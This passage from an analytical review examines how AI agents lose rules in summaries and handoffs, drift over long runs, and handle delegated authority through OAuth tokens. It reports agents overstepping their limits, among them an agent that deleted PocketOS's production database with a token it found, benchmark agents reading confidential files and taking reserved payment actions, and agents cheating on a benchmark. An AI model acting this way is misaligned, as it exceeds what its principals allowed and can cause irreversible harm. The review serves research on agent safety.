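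The losses were concentrated in rules specific to one organisation, where violations rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, which models often follow without being told. The delivery-note condition in the invoice case is vulnerable because it is specific to one organisation. There was no loss when a rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, or when the harness re-inserted it after each compaction. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so 30% should not be read as a typical rate for companies.

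Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer and more realistic work. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Each new summary was based on the last, so an omitted rule rarely reappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

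Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how often compaction happened, so an evaluation based only on those scores would have missed the loss of rules. Agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain when the cheating started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

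Neither study tested an agent built on a model released in the second half of 2026. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries. But there was a large gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 even though they came out within weeks of each other, so there is little reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

### Memories that repeat mistakes

Stored memory fits the idea of long-term decay best, because it outlasts the session. Suppose the reconciliation agent pays one invoice without a delivery note and saves the lesson that this supplier does not need one. Next time, it retrieves the lesson and pays without a note again. The record of that payment looks like further evidence for the lesson. Deleting the lesson would not be enough, because the agent could derive it again from the payment records.

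Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. They found that earlier faulty lessons were associated with later ones, which they describe as consistent with the cycle. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs after researchers added errors to its initial memory.

An agent that keeps memories will change with use, but memory does not generally make agents worse, despite the title of Wang and colleagues' paper. They tested three models on three benchmarks, with ten rounds of memory updates. In all nine combinations, agents that stored lessons did better than a basic agent with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, succeeded on 84.7% of household tasks with stored lessons and 70.4% without. Agents that stored records of past attempts did better still in seven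 of the nine combinations. Some designs did make agents worse. One existing memory method reduced Llama-4-Scout's success on the household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

### Decay over whole runs

The most direct test of decay is whether an agent's hazard, the probability that it fails at the next step if it has behaved well so far, rises during a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, estimated the hazard from 84,540 runs with eight models. It adapted a psychology experiment in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take the small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting.

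The reported failure rate was 17.6%, and 6.2% of runs failed at the first step, so about a third of the failures happened before there was any history to cause decay. The hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it hasn't failed already, followed three patterns. It stayed low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It started high and then fell for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it was high early and rose again late, and only this late rise looks like decay.

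An agent told at the start to play a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking the small reward as one told to play an adult. The rules allowed the agent to take this reward at any time, so an agent that "failed" was impatient but broke no instruction. The models were mostly small or old. The study is good evidence that agents have no single pattern of decay, but it provides little evidence of how current business agents behave over weeks.

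In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. At each turn t, they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities, qₜ, were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, pₜ. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log(qₜ(y)/pₜ(y)), which is zero when the two match. The models either rewrote a passage under increasingly contradictory requests or played customers in a test of service agents. Over about eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer test, reminders of the goal reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

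The researchers then plotted the change from one turn to the next, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ, against the current value, Dₜ. Without reminders, the slopes were between −0.96 and −1.43. The researchers interpreted this as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards a stable level. But random noise around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The results count against rapid, unlimited growth in these conversations, but they cannot show that anything would limit drift over hundreds of turns.

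*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, found that a single instruction at the start of a conversation worked about as well as periodic reminders, which reduced a model's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. The pilot used nine simulated users and 12-turn conversations.

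### The argument that decay is inevitable

In *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, Liu (2026) argues the opposite, that every agent system must decay unless something outside it intervenes. Liu calls this the Entropy Principle and derives it from 22 premises about how agents work. (A different Liu wrote the pilot.) The table below groups premises with similar answers in one row.

| Premises | Claim | Assessment |
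|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Language is imprecise, and models choose tokens partly at random. | True, but just as true on the first day as on the hundredth. |
| 2 | Ambiguity never shrinks as agents process it. | False in general. An agent can ask the user or check a record. |
| 4, 6 | Handoffs lose information, and later ones amplify the loss. | Often true of free text. A separate field can carry an amount intact, and a later agent can correct an error. |
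| 5, 11 | Compression drops information and can distort the rest. | Experiments confirm that summaries drop rules, but a harness can protect chosen text. |
| 7 | Nothing checks that the receiver understood the sender. | A common default that designers can change. |
| 8 | Nobody can recover pruned memory. | False if the harness keeps a full log. |
| 9 | Retrieval from memory is probabilistic. | True of search by similarity, but a lookup by invoice number is exact. |
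| 10, 13 | Copies of a fact, and parallel subtasks, can become inconsistent. | True of some designs. Shared records and database transactions can prevent it. |
| 12, 14 | Tasks outgrow the context, and pipelines find errors late. | True of some designs. Files can hold the overflow, and checks can follow each step. |
| 15, 17 | Feedback is ambiguous, and self-evaluation is biased. | Only partly true. A rejected payment is clear feedback, and a separate program can do the checking. |
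| 16, 18 | Feedback comes late, and corrections may not last. | Often true, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean that corrections disappear. |
| 19 | Small deviations add up until they cause a visible failure. | True only if they neither cancel out nor get corrected. |
| 20 | Nothing removes accumulated errors from the system. | False. A restart removes those in the context. |
| 21, 22 | Varied tasks and complex systems decay faster. | Plausible, but Liu's results on complexity are mixed. |

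Results were mixed in a test in which several workers used the same data at once. Increasing the number of workers from two to ten raised the corruption rate from 72% to 98% when all of them were writing, but lowered it from 34% to 7% when some were reading.

Even if every premise about possible errors were true, it would not follow that an unchanged agent drifts as it runs. Most of these premises explain why an agent makes mistakes, and they could all be true of an agent whose error rate stays at 5%. The argument that the error rate rises depends on premises 19 and 20, which are among the weakest.

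The proposed law also conflicts with Liu's definition of disorder, S, as a weighted average of shortfalls in the accuracy of communication between agents, task accuracy and consistency across sessions. Each shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so S cannot exceed 1, but the law, S(t) = S₀e^(αt), grows without limit. At Liu's estimated rate of α = 0.0046 per round, disorder increases tenfold in 500 rounds, so any system that started above 0.1 would have exceeded 1 by then. A figure in the same paper gives α as 0.040 for an unprotected system, which would shorten the doubling time from about 150 rounds to 17.

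The paper's more than 40,000 trials do not establish whether an unchanged agent drifts, because most were separate short tests that did not follow agents over time. In one relay test, messages kept 87.40% of their key points in the smaller set of trials and 87.36% in the larger one, which shows that the estimate is stable but does not measure decay over time. The most relevant figure is agents' adherence to rules, which fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. That would be a serious decline, but Liu reports it in one sentence and does not compare these agents with a fresh one, so it is unclear whether the agents had changed or the work had become harder.

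### What a restart undoes

Liu recommends scheduled reinitialisation, which fits poorly with the premise that nothing removes errors. Because the model's parameters have not changed, a new session with the original instructions and no stored memory should behave like one on the first day, apart from random variation. A restart therefore undoes drift caused by a long context, imitation of earlier replies or a bad summary. It also discards instructions the user gave during the session, so somebody has to supply them again.

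Restarting an agent does not repair its stored memory if the new session loads the same files. If a fresh agent handles a dispute correctly with an empty memory but not with the old memory, the fault is probably in the memory.

A restart also cannot reverse what the agent has already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes this point about agents that send money, delete messages or change settings. If a reconciliation agent has paid a supplier $4,800 without a delivery note, clearing its context may prevent another such payment, but the company still has to recover the money.

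## How authority passes from a person to an agent and on to others

The reconciliation agent in the invoice case could pay $4,800 because the payment tool accepted that it was acting for the finance manager. Both agents used the manager's authority, which they held through delegation. They had no money of their own and no standing with the supplier.

An agent acts on behalf of a principal when it uses the principal's powers, with the principal's consent, for the principal's purposes. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) bases its model of this on contract law, where delegation passes a duty from a delegator to a delegate, who performs it for an obligee. Here the manager is the delegator, the assistant agent is the delegate, and the supplier, which would receive any payment due, is the obligee. The assistant agent then passed part of the duty to the reconciliation agent.

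A permission determines what a computer system will let an agent do, while an instruction tells the agent what the principal wants. Either can be broader than the other. If the manager had asked for a $6,000 payment when the tool's limit was $5,000, the tool would have rejected the request and somebody would have seen an error. In the actual case, the permission was broader than the instruction because the tool did not check for a delivery note, and a gap of that kind produces no error.

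Delegation also differs from impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes the two by identity. Under impersonation, the system that receives a request cannot tell the agent from the person, so the payment log would show the manager paying the supplier. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the log can show the reconciliation agent paying on the manager's behalf. Impersonation need not give the agent more power, because a company can still restrict the agent to one service, one hour or even a single use. But the company cannot apply stricter rules to agents than to people, such as requiring a second approval above $1,000, if the agents' requests appear to come from people.

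### Access tokens and token exchange

Online services commonly handle delegation with access tokens. A token is a string that a program attaches to its requests, so it never needs the user's password. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, the user approves an application's access, an authorization server issues the token, and the service checks the token before it responds. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

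One common format, the JSON Web Token, contains named fields called claims. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person the request is for, "aud" (audience) identifies the service that should accept the token, "exp" gives its expiry time and "scope" lists its permissions. The authorization server typically signs the token so that services can detect changes to it.

An agent that receives a token for one service often has to call another, and RFC 8693 lets it exchange the token for a new one. The agent sends the authorization server the token it received, specifies the service and permissions it wants, and can include a second token that proves its own identity. The server checks what it receives, applies the company's policy and returns a new token. Without the second token, the exchange can only produce impersonation, but if the agent includes it, the server may add an "act" (actor)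 claim that identifies the agent now acting. At the next exchange, the server can put the old "act" claim inside the new one, so the most deeply nested claim identifies the earliest actor.

### The invoice case, token by token

Suppose the company had set up its tokens carefully. At 10:00 the manager approves the task, and the assistant agent gets a token to send to the reconciliation agent. At 10:20 the reconciliation agent exchanges it for a token that the payment tool will accept.

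| Claim | Token sent to the reconciliation agent | Token sent to the payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| sub (acting for) | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| act (current actor) | Assistant agent | Reconciliation agent |
| act within act (earlier actor) | None | Assistant agent |
| aud (recipient) | Reconciliation agent | Payment tool |
| scope (permissions) | invoices:read, payments:create | payments:create |
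| Company's own claim | This invoice, at most $5,000 | This invoice, at most $5,000 |
| exp (expiry) | 11:00 | 10:25 |

Everything in the second token is correct. The manager authorised a settlement of this invoice for up to $5,000, the reconciliation agent is acting for the manager, and both agents appear in the chain. The tool therefore makes the payment, which is wrong because no claim covers the delivery note. The company could add a claim about the note and connect the payment tool to the warehouse records, but only if somebody foresaw the condition. Next week the manager might set a different condition, such as paying only after a colleague has inspected the parts.

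Jones and colleagues also require a service to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor. They describe nested actors, which are the earlier ones, as "informational only". Suppose the security team learns that the assistant agent has been omitting conditions and wants the payment tool to refuse any request that came through that agent. The tool would have to break the standard. The authorization server could instead refuse the exchange at 10:20, when the assistant agent is still the current actor in the incoming token. At any later exchange, the assistant agent would be an earlier actor.

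The chain in a token may also be incomplete. The authorization server may omit the "act" claim, and the standard has no rules for preserving a chain over several exchanges. If a token lists one agent, a payment tool cannot determine whether others were involved, so the token is also less reliable as an audit record.

In the table, the permissions shrink from reading invoices and making payments to making payments alone. Ibrahim and Li argue that this narrowing, often called attenuation, should happen along the whole chain. If Sₖ is the set of permissions at step k, the minimum rule is Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ, so no later agent can do anything an earlier one could not. Agents could satisfy that rule by passing on everything they have, so somebody still has to decide what each step needs. RFC 8693 allows narrowing but does not require it. A careless request can also produce a broad token, because the token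 covers every requested permission at every requested service. An agent that asks for invoices:read and payments:create at both the accounting ledger and the payment tool gets four rights, even if it needed only two.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a lost or misused token, and a token in one of the standard's examples lasts only 60 seconds. However, revoking a token does not necessarily revoke another that was issued in exchange for it, because the standard leaves that choice to each implementation. If the manager changes their mind at 10:21 and the company revokes the assistant agent's token, the reconciliation agent's token may still work until 10:25.

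RFC 8693 sets no limit on the number of agents in a chain, so a company that wants a limit has to set it in its own policy. The standard does define a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party that may act for the subject. The authorization server can check this claim before granting a token exchange to control who joins the chain.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, gives a well-known example in computer security of a program misusing authority it legitimately holds. The essay tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX because it stored usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the billing records, according to a summary from EPFL.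 One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. *Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the administrator. The compiler used the administrator's authority to carry out the user's request. The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have to pass the compiler one for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not pass one for it.

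AI agents are easily turned into confused deputies because their instructions and the material they read both arrive as text. Suppose the reconciliation agent had standing permission to pay any bill, and the supplier's agent persuaded it to pay a second one that nobody at the company had approved. The supplier's agent has no access to the company's bank account, so it would have been using the reconciliation agent's access. A token limited to one invoice would prevent this, provided the reconciliation agent had no broader credential. The original $4,800 payment was a different failure, since the agent used the right authority on the right invoice but never received one of the manager's conditions.

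### Proposals for agent identity

Several groups are trying to fill the gaps in RFC 8693. Two proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that published the standard. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have useful parts but no consistent way to represent agents acting for people or to mark what type of entity an actor is.

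Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out rules for the actor chain. Each workflow would keep the same identifier from start to finish. The authorization server would add an agent to the chain only when that agent acts towards the next one, not when it merely receives a token. A company could let each service see the whole chain, a selected part or only the current actor. It could also either rely on the authorization server's assertion or require each agent to sign a proof of its own step. These choices produce six versions of the scheme.

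Signed proofs would make it harder for the assistant agent to disappear from the record. The draft also lists limits on chain depth among its security requirements. But it excludes "application payload safety or business authorization policy", so its proofs could show that the assistant agent took part without revealing that it had omitted the delivery note.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In the paper, NIST asks how organisations should identify and control agents that act with limited supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew over 600 formal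 responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, propose relying less on fixed tokens. Their system keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom and checks it whenever an agent requests access. A delegation can carry conditions, such as applying only inside the company's network. Removing a link from the graph would take effect at the next request. They support the design with proofs and with speed tests on synthetic data, which do not show how agents behave under it.

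When the company in the invoice case switched its assistant agent to a newer model, the agent's name in a token would have stayed the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to its measured behaviour, a fingerprint of its model, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation from a human. A different model would then no longer match the old identity. The proposal is aimed at open markets where agents trade with strangers. A company that rents a model would depend on the provider for the fingerprint.

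The systems in use are simpler. According to Ibrahim and Li, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an industry standard for connecting agents to tools, requires OAuth 2.1, which handles delegation and scopes as OAuth 2.0 does. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers of Railway, a cloud hosting company, can create tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that outside applications can use OAuth with permissions the user grants. Railway's MCP server issues short-lived tokens after the user approves access in a browser. None of these options, as Abdelwahab describes them, records a chain of agents.

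### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent used one of Railway's account-wide tokens to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is a separate setup for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which contained both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

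PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway restored the data after Crane wrote his post, according to both Abdelwahab and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. A project token might not have prevented the deletion, because it restricts where an agent can act, and managing domains for the live service presumably required access to the live environment. A token that allowed only changes to domains would have prevented the deletion.

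The case was closer to impersonation than to delegation, because Railway's API handled the request as it would have handled one from an engineer's script. The token was also long-lived and stored on disk, so any program that found it could use it. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since added the same delay to its API.

When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" attracted much of the attention, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted because, as Live Science points out, models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation.

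### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Tighter tokens could prevent some deletions like this one, but agents doing open-ended work need some latitude, and they may use it in ways their principals would not approve. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) studies authorization drift, in which an agent exceeds its authority while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved. Despite its name, it is not a kind of behavioural drift, because it requires no change from a baseline.

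The researchers define an agent's boundary by the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. A run counts as drift if even one action crosses the boundary. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks with simulated tools. Each task has an authorised way to finish and several tempting but unnecessary extras. In one example, a user asked for a quarterly financial report to be summarised for the marketing team. One agent read the report, emailed the summary and stopped. Another noticed a reference to a coming board meeting, opened the confidential board minutes and added the next quarter's budget plans to the email.

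Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs from 13 models, including some runs with more elaborate harnesses. The table gives results for five of the models with a basic harness.

| Model | Finished the task | Overstepped | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
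| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The six models that finished more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick rarely overstepped, but it also rarely finished a task, and an agent that does little has few chances to exceed its authority. Reading too much data was the most common violation for every model. For the three models that overstepped in more than half of their runs, any task that led to overstepping at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts.

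The paper concludes that more capable models overstep more, and the correlation across the 13 models is 0.86. However, this pattern may have more to do with the Claude and Qwen families than with capability. All six of the strongest models belong to those families, and in an analysis of individual runs that accounted for model family and subject area, finishing the task had no clear association with overstepping (odds ratio 1.02, p = 0.82).

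Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one run finished without it on 86.18% of the tasks analysed. That standard is easy to meet when eight models made up to 32 attempts at each task, and on the average task about a third of the runs finished without overstepping. But there were only 35 tasks that models finished solely by overstepping.

A harness that separated planning from execution cut overstepping by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%, so the agent was safer mostly because it got less done. A strict enough token would also have blocked the board minutes, but writing one requires knowing in advance which files the task needs. Ibrahim and Li point out that agents can come up with actions nobody listed beforehand.

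These rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A task passed an automatic check only if two trial models overstepped in at least two of eight runs. An AI critic revised the tasks that failed. After three rounds, 314 of 647 still had not passed and went to human review. The trial models overstepped in an average of 1.02 of eight runs (about 13%) on the first drafts, and averaged 39% on the finished benchmark. Some of the revisions repaired faulty tasks, so added temptation may not explain the whole increase. One of the trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the highest rate in the table, possibly in part because it was used to select the tasks.

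The boundaries are also partly implicit. In one task, the agent must set up a meeting poll and make the follow-up fit "our usual communication style". A human assistant might reasonably read the team's earlier messages to learn that style, and people could disagree about whether this goes beyond the request.

A single annotator audited 20 of the tasks. Fourteen (70%) had a feasible authorised path, 14 had valid success criteria, and only 12 passed all five checks. A path counted as feasible only if every step was necessary and every input came from the instruction or an earlier result. This strictness may be why the 70% is lower than the 86.18% of tasks with a clean run. But the 86.18% also depends on a language model applying success criteria that the audit found invalid in six of the 20 tasks.

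Cao and colleagues' benchmark included no OpenAI or Google models, and each run involved one agent working for one user. It did not test sub-agents, which might overstep more often because they usually know less about the original principal's wishes.

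## Whether the last agent still does what the first person asked

Correct tokens would not have prevented the $4,800 payment, because the reconciliation agent never received the delivery-note condition. A delegation chain is faithful if the last agent still acts on the purpose, conditions and exceptions of the first request, even if it never sees the original wording.

Three messages show what happened to the delivery-note condition.

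| Message | Wording | The condition |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's instruction to the assistant agent | "Settle the dispute over this invoice for up to $5,000, but only if a delivery note exists." | Intact |
| Handoff form for the reconciliation agent | Maximum amount: $5,000. "Settle the dispute." | Missing |
| Reconciliation agent's opening message to the supplier's agent | "We would like to settle this invoice. What amount would you accept?" | Missing |

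The summary "Settle the dispute" leaves out the condition. By ordinary standards it is a good summary, since it is short and true and states the goal. Adding six words, "only if a delivery note exists", would have given the reconciliation agent a reason to ask for the note.

### Facts survive summaries better than rules

*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes delegation as a way to work around the limits of the context window, and includes deciding what context a sub-agent needs in the skill of delegating.

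As in compaction, a model that summarises for another agent seems to lose rules more readily than facts. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent summarised a conversation for another. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed and restrictions such as "do not include in the final report". A language model scored each item in the summary from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). When summaries were limited to 25 words, facts scored 0.97 to 1.00 across four models, while restrictions scored only 0.53 to 0.69. Without the hard limit, restrictions scored 0.88 to 0.95 in the three models tested, so much of the loss came from making the summaries so short.

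To test whether this happens because models treat restrictions as background, the researchers relabelled the same restrictions as instructions. The change made little difference.

The loss also depends on the model. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated customer checks at a bank, where some facts had to cross two handoffs to reach the agent that needed them. Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 such facts in a fixed pipeline and 22 of 26 when an orchestrator used sub-agents. gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18, respectively. When a risk signal was lost, agents failed to escalate a suspicious case. They also escalated a customer who merely shared a name with a politically exposed person, because a mismatch in birth date and nationality had been lost. But only 8 of 596 episodes met all the requirements for success, so these agents would probably have done the job badly even with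 perfect handoffs.

### A condition can survive as a remark

A handoff can mention a condition in a way that keeps it from having any effect. If the assistant agent had written "No delivery note on file yet; the warehouse will follow up", the reconciliation agent would have known the note was missing and might still have paid.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,296 simulated episodes. In each, a reviewing agent correctly identified an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a particular kind of handoff, and another agent chose what to do. The researchers counted a condition as weakened if the handoff omitted it, deferred it, turned it into a caveat or left out details needed to act on it.

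| Kind of handoff | Condition weakened or lost | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Condition copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, but with the same fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Condition absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated descriptions of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Responsibility for the condition deferred | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

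Deferring responsibility led to about twice as many forbidden actions as repeated compression, although it damaged fewer handoffs. A plausible reason is that the next agent takes a note that someone else will handle the approval as permission to continue, whereas a garbled summary may only leave it unsure.

The experiment deliberately produced handoffs of each kind, and the acting agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so the percentages do not estimate how often this happens in companies. They show how much a handoff's wording affects what the next agent does when it cannot see anything else.

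### Unstated context and ambiguous phrases

Some of what a sub-agent needs was never in the request. The manager might know that this supplier has billed for missing parts before, and not think to mention it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compare this to a problem in aviation and medicine, where senior staff overestimate what their juniors know and give them incomplete requests. Juniors may also hesitate to question a senior, and the paper suggests that models trained to be agreeable could behave similarly.

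*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs of agents working for different principals, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes asked a peer to analyse a file that only the asking agent had. Some peers said they did not have it, while others answered from assumptions without mentioning that it was missing. When delegating tasks, agents also frequently dropped or changed limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements.

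Two agents can also read the same phrase differently. *Silent Semantic Drift* gives the example of a buyer's agent that asks for "the standard concentration" of a chemical. Each agent looks up "standard" in its own company's catalogue and finds a different product, and both record a successful agreement. In the invoice case, "settle" could mean agreeing on an amount for the manager to approve, or paying it. The essay argues that people avoid such misunderstandings by constantly checking that they mean the same thing, and that agents rarely check. It does not measure how often agents misunderstand each other, but the runs in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* support the point about checking, because no agent in them returned to a source to test a peer's factual claim.

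### Sub-agents that finish the job anyway

A sub-agent may receive a condition and still put its own part of the task first. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, agents had to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch without issuing any payments. There was no attacker. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and groups of peers in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors passed work down to other agents, the figure was 11.7%, rising to 19.8% with three levels.

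The researchers attribute the overstepping to supervisors losing the user's limits when they restate the task. Over 70% of the losses they identified occurred at the first handoff. But their results suggest that lost instructions explain only part of the overstepping. In three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the language model that judged the traces found the limit weakened or missing in only 1.3%. In a comparison with human labels, the judge missed about one in six losses, far too few to explain the gap. Most of these agents apparently still had the limit in their instructions and took the action anyway. A worker might, for instance, mistake its supervisor's assignment for the approval that only the user could give.

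GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern. It lost the limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs but rarely took a reserved action. When Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and about 9% for Nano alone. Sol's handoffs left out the limit, and without it Nano was more likely than Sol to take reserved actions. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the higher rate when they were combined.

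### Agents that change sides or wander off

An agent in a long conversation can start to act for the wrong party. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. They define echoing as when an agent abandons its role and mirrors its partner. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

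The study covered 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations, including some medical consultations. Echoing rates in the negotiations ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and subject. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply purchases. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that did not, at 32.8% compared with 37.7%. The researchers looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a completed transaction, about 93% of the total, so a measure of completed deals would have missed every case they found.

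Telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer did not eliminate echoing, and periodically refreshing each agent's role disrupted the conversation. Requiring every reply to include a field stating the agent's role worked better, reducing the echoing rate to about 9%. That test left out the Gemini models, one of which had echoed in 64% to 73% of negotiations, so comparing 9% with the overall average exaggerates the benefit. All the models in the study are now old.

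Agents can also drift away from a problem they are all trying to solve. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3.1 agents debate each problem for seven rounds and scored the group's answer after every round. They defined problem drift as a net fall in the score over successive rounds. It affected 7% to 21% of debates on reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, and 75% to 89% on writing tasks such as translation. The writing figures are probably inflated, because the score measured similarity to a reference text and could fall after a harmless rewording. Between 9% and 45% of drifting debates recovered, depending on the task.

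Eight experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress in 35%, poor feedback in 26%, a lack of clarity in 25% and failure to follow the task in 21%. They found none of the listed errors in 17%. Agents often agreed early and then kept making small changes that worsened the answer.

In one test of 373 debates, adding an agent that gave feedback when a debate drifted reduced the number of drifting debates from 49 to about 40. Redoing the round instead reduced it to about 36. Both methods used the correct answers to decide when to intervene, and a company would not have those answers. The automatic detector was much less useful, since only 15% of its alarms were correct.

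### How many failures come from misalignment between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of failures in multi-agent systems. Its taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 failure modes into problems with specifications, misalignment between agents and problems with verification. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32% of the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The 37% figure that still circulates comes from an earlier version of the paper.

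Even the 32% figure overstates failures between agents, because 13.2 percentage points of it are cases where an agent's actions did not match its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Withheld information accounts for only 0.85 points, but handoff loss could be more common than that, since an annotator could reasonably classify a dropped condition as a specification problem. A language model also did most of the labelling, and the traces came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

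### When the letter and the purpose conflict

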